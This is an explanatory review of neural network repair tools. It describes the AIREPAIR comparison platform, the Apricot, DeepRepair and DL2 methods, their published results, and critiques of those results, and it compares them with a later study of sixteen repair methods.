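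None of these methods guarantees a limit on how much the quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's on new inputs. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) aim to provide one in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*. They join the original and compressed networks into one that outputs the difference between them, then calculate every difference that a given set of inputs can produce. If the largest difference is too big, they retrain the compressed network to match the original more closely and check again. The number of cases to check can grow exponentially, and they demonstrated the method only on handwritten digits.

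## What does AIREPAIR do, and what did its comparison show?

QNNRepair is one of dozens of repair tools, and a developer with a faulty network has no easy way to choose among them. Some run on PyTorch and others on TensorFlow, the two main neural network libraries. They also use different file formats, require different data and produce different kinds of output. AIREPAIR handles the preparation that these differences require.

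### Running three tools with one command

The user supplies a trained model and, for most tools, a dataset. AIREPAIR supports four standard image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes in the same format as MNIST), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes instead of ten).

AIREPAIR first converts the model to the format that each tool needs, using an existing converter, MMdnn. The converted network should give the same output as the original on every input. AIREPAIR then uses the package manager Anaconda to create a separate software environment for each tool, so that the tools' libraries cannot interfere with each other. It runs the repairs, logs their memory and processor use, and measures the model before and after.

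One command can start all of this. Song and colleagues give an example that applies three tools to a ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers:

| Part of the command | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `python AIRepair.py` | Starts the platform |
| `--method apricot deeprepair dl2` | Names the three tools to run |
| `--pretrained cifar10_resnet34_baseline.pt` | Gives the file that holds the trained model |
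| `--dataset cifar10` | Chooses the images |
| `--net_arch resnet --depth 34` | Describes the network's structure |

The last part is necessary because PyTorch can save either a whole model or only its weights. If the file holds only weights, AIREPAIR has to rebuild the layers before it can load the weights.

The `--auto` option selects default settings for each tool. For DeepRepair on this network, these are 60 passes through the training data at a learning rate of 0.1, which is closer to a new training run than to a small correction. Developers often use that rate to train a ResNet from scratch.

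The platform has three measures of success. The first is ordinary accuracy. The second, "confusion accuracy", is what statisticians call precision:

P = TP / (TP + FP)

If the network labels 100 images "dog" and 90 of them show dogs, then TP (true positives) is 90, FP (false positives) is 10, and P is 90%, no matter how many other dogs the network missed. Song and colleagues define this measure but publish no results for it. The third measure, constraint accuracy, comes from DL2, one of the repair tools.

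### How the tools change a network

*Apricot* (Zhang and Chan, 2019) repairs a network by first training several copies of it on different subsets of the training data. When the original misclassifies an image, Apricot moves each weight towards the average of the copies that got the image right, away from the copies that got it wrong, or both. It then trains the adjusted network on the full training set and repeats the cycle.

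DeepRepair uses style transfer, which redraws one image with the visual texture of another. It learns the look of the failing images, applies it to ordinary training images, and trains the network on the results.

DL2 adds a logical condition to training. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate the condition into a penalty that is zero only when the network satisfies it, and training then reduces this penalty together with the usual error. For CIFAR-100, they sort the 100 classes into 20 groups, such as people and trees, and require each group's total probability p to be either below a small number ε or above 1 − ε. Leaving aside exact ties, the penalty for one group is:

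max(p − ε, 0) × max(1 − ε − p, 0)

With ε = 0.05, a network that gives "people" a probability of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.19. At 0.97 the second factor is zero, so there is no penalty.

Constraint accuracy is the share of predictions that satisfy the condition. It measures how strongly a network's predictions concentrate in one group, whether or not that group is the right one. Song and colleagues treat it as a measure of robustness, and explain that mistaking a boy for a man is less serious than mistaking him for a bicycle. But the condition does not separate these two mistakes, because a network that is 99% sure the boy is a bicycle also puts almost all the probability in one group and so satisfies it.

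It is also unclear what constraint accuracy means outside CIFAR-100. Song and colleagues report it on all four datasets but describe only the condition about the 20 groups, which Fischer and colleagues used only for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues tested other conditions, for example that a picture of a car must score higher for "truck" than for "dog".

Two further tools repair recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep an internal state. DeepState selects test inputs for retraining by looking at how that state changes. RNNRepair builds a simplified model of the states to trace an error back to the training data that influenced it. (Song describes DeepState in the thesis as a combination of symbolic execution and state exploration, which better fits an unrelated program of the same name for testing C and C++ code.)

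### Results on eight image classifiers

Song and colleagues ran Apricot, DeepRepair and DL2 on eight networks. The thesis has the more complete set of results. All changes are in percentage points:

| Network | Accuracy before | Apricot | DeepRepair | DL2 | Constraint accuracy before | DeepRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.05% | −2.65 | +0.50 | −2.16 | 90.51% | −9.46 | +9.30 |
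| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 91.34% | −0.38 | −1.27 | +0.23 | 90.27% | −8.82 | +9.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.42% | −3.40 | −4.14 | −1.95 | 90.66% | −12.77 | +5.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.84% | +9.02 | +10.91 | +0.87 | 86.62% | −37.62 | −0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 44.16% | +13.74 | +21.42 | +1.17 | 85.95% | −34.95 | −0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 47.36% | +11.15 | +20.32 | −1.16 | 85.21% | −29.71 | −0.40 |
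| MNIST | 99.45% | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.08 | 99.96% | −0.43 | +2.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.20% | +0.61 | +0.47 | +0.28 | 100% | −4.10 | +6.27 |

On CIFAR-10, repair usually lowered accuracy. DL2 was the only tool that improved the ResNet-34, raising its accuracy by 0.23 points and its constraint accuracy by 9.61 points. On CIFAR-100, DeepRepair raised the ResNet-34's accuracy from 44.16% to 65.58% but lowered its constraint accuracy from 85.95% to 51.00%.

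That fall may not be a loss. Before repair, the network put nearly all its probability in one group on 86% of images but classified only 44% correctly, so lower confidence would better match its accuracy.

Song and colleagues did not measure constraint accuracy for Apricot because Apricot is not designed to improve robustness. But users of a comparison platform also need to know which properties a tool makes worse, including those it was not designed to improve.

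In their conference slides, Song and colleagues count five integrated tools, and Song's thesis gives the results for the other two, DeepState and RNNRepair. Both were applied to three kinds of recurrent network trained on MNIST, with starting accuracies between 98.54% and 98.93%. DeepState raised accuracy by 0.05, 0.19 and 0.18 percentage points, while RNNRepair lowered it by 0.09, 0.06 and 0.33. Song writes that both tools helped on a mixed set of test images but gives no figures.

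The authors conclude that no tool is best on every network and every measure. The table supports this, since each of the three tools has the highest accuracy on at least one network. They also say the tools "seem to complement each other highly" and suggest combining them. For that to work, the tools would have to correct different images, which the authors did not check.

The smallest differences are also uncertain. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the gains are 6, 17 and 8 more correct answers. Song and colleagues repeated each experiment (three times, according to the thesis), but they report the best result from several settings and do not show how much the repetitions varied.

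### Did the CIFAR-100 networks need repair or more training?

The gains of 9 to 21 points on CIFAR-100 are by far the largest in the table. Song and colleagues take them as a sign that Apricot and DeepRepair work better on networks that perform poorly, so it matters why these networks did. The three ResNets scored between 44% and 47%, while ResNets that learn from all of CIFAR-100's labels usually exceed 70%.

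Song trained the baselines with DL2's code after setting the weight of the logical condition to zero. Song mentions that the DL2 experiments on CIFAR-100 use partly labelled data. In those experiments, Fischer and colleagues gave the network labels for only 20% of the training images, kept another 60% as unlabelled images, and used the rest for validation. Their baseline scored 45.20%, in the same range as Song's three.

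So the baselines probably learned from labels for about 10,000 of the 50,000 images. If Apricot and DeepRepair then trained on all the labels, they had five times as many, and almost any further training would have raised accuracy. DL2 would have kept the smaller set, which fits with its accuracy barely changing. This would also explain why there were no large gains on CIFAR-10, where Fischer and colleagues trained with every label.

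Song and colleagues could test this by training each baseline for longer on the same data as the repair tools, without repair. They report no such control, so the CIFAR-100 gains are not good evidence that either tool repairs networks. They also report no control without repair for QNNRepair.

### Figures and advice that do not fit the tools

In the table, DL2 raises constraint accuracy by 2.55 points from 99.96% and by 6.27 points from 100%. Both results are impossible, even if the gains are relative changes, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Either the starting values or the gains must be wrong.

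Several of Song and colleagues' results differ from those in the tools' original papers, although they write that the results are similar. Zhang and Chan reported that Apricot improved all five of their networks, by 0.35 to 2.81 points. In Song's table, it made all three CIFAR-10 networks worse and improved the CIFAR-100 networks by 9 points or more. Fischer and colleagues found that DL2 raised constraint accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.80% to 90.85%, whereas Song found a slight decrease. Song and colleagues also state that they wrote patches for DL2 because it did not originally support MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but Fischer and colleagues had used both datasets in their own experiments.

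In practice, all three tools retrain the network, although they are supposed to represent the three families of repair: direct weight modification (Apricot), retraining (DeepRepair) and added structure (DL2). Apricot retrains the network in every cycle, and Song lists it under retraining elsewhere in the thesis. DL2 changes the training objective and leaves the architecture unchanged.

This undermines the advice that Song and colleagues draw from the experiments. They suggest trying direct weight modification first, then retraining, then adding new parts. They recommend direct modification for simple networks because it needs no training or test data and no graphics processor. But Apricot, the only tool they tested in that category, needs the whole training set. It also takes several hours, according to *Arachne* (2019), because each repair includes a training loop. The advice may suit tools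 that edit weights without training, but the comparison did not include any.

The table has no row for QNNRepair, although Song writes in the thesis that AIREPAIR integrates the group's own methods and that the group evaluated QNNRepair within it. In another chapter, Song says that the platform's methods work only on full-precision models.

### Sixteen methods under the same rules

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) later made a similar comparison on a larger scale. It aimed to address two reasons, found in an earlier interview study, why companies do not use repair tools. Practitioners distrust the published results, because researchers test their methods on different data and sometimes use test images for the repair itself. The 2025 study cites the original work on DeepRepair as one example of non-standard testing. Practitioners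 also worry that a repair will damage other properties of the model.

You and colleagues collected 36 methods and tested 16. They excluded one because it was too old and 19 because the code was unavailable or they could not reproduce or adapt the method. They cite AIREPAIR but built their own platform. They divided each dataset into four parts, for training, repair, choosing the best repaired model and the final test. Song and colleagues do not describe such a division. You and colleagues ran each method three times on each of five networks, from a small digit classifier to DenseNet-121, a 249-layer network for ImageNet.

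Even with a common format, 17 of the 80 combinations of method and network failed. Some methods ran out of memory or reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Others did not suit the network. For example, REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, and NeuRecover needs earlier versions of the model from its training history. AIREPAIR can convert files and install libraries, but it cannot remove these requirements.

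You and colleagues grouped the methods by how much of the network they target:

| Target of the repair | Average share of errors corrected | Average relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | −0.50% |
| Individual neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% |

The methods in the first row, which include Apricot and DeepRepair, retrain or fine-tune the network. Methods that adjust individual neurons, as QNNRepair does, lost the most accuracy on average.

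Apricot did very well on the digit classifier, correcting over 70% of the errors and raising accuracy from 97.90% to about 99.1%. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some images have no colour, it corrected 2.62% of errors, but accuracy fell from 65.54% to 65.11%. It failed on DenseNet-121, with an accuracy loss of more than 10%. It was also slow, taking nearly 14 hours on the digit classifier and 227 hours on a CIFAR-10 network.

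DeepRepair changed accuracy less, from 97.90% to 98.01% on the digits, from 90.33% to 90.30% on a face classifier, and from 65.54% to 65.53% on CIFAR-10S. It turned fewer correct predictions into wrong ones than Apricot did, on average 0.48% of test images compared with 2.25%. It took about four and a half hours on the CIFAR-10 network.

You and your colleagues conclude that current repair methods work better on small models than on large ones. The trend is clear for Apricot, but the larger networks also had harder images to classify, which may explain some or all of the difference.

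Side effects were common. Only 11 of the 63 combinations that worked corrected more than 5% of errors without lowering accuracy. No method was in the top group on all five measures: accuracy, errors corrected, robustness to small deliberate changes in the input, fairness between groups, and avoidance of new errors. Three methods never lowered accuracy. Of these, FSGMix made small gains on all five networks, but GenMuNN corrected nothing on four of them and VERE ran on only one.

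In both studies, no tool was best at everything, and small networks were easier to repair. You and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence for combining tools. They found that Apricot and another method, HybridRepair, corrected largely different images. In a separate test on the face classifier, they combined the original network's predictions with those of the Apricot-repaired version. This reduced the side effects and kept overall accuracy relatively high.

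The two studies disagree about networks that start with low accuracy. Song and colleagues found these easier to repair, but in the later study, by You and colleagues, neither Apricot nor DeepRepair improved the CIFAR-10S network, which had the lowest starting accuracy of the five. This fits the suspicion that the CIFAR-100 gains came from extra labels. The studies' advice differs too. You and colleagues also recommend Apricot for small networks, but only for users with plenty of time. For large networks, they suggest fine-tuning methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair.
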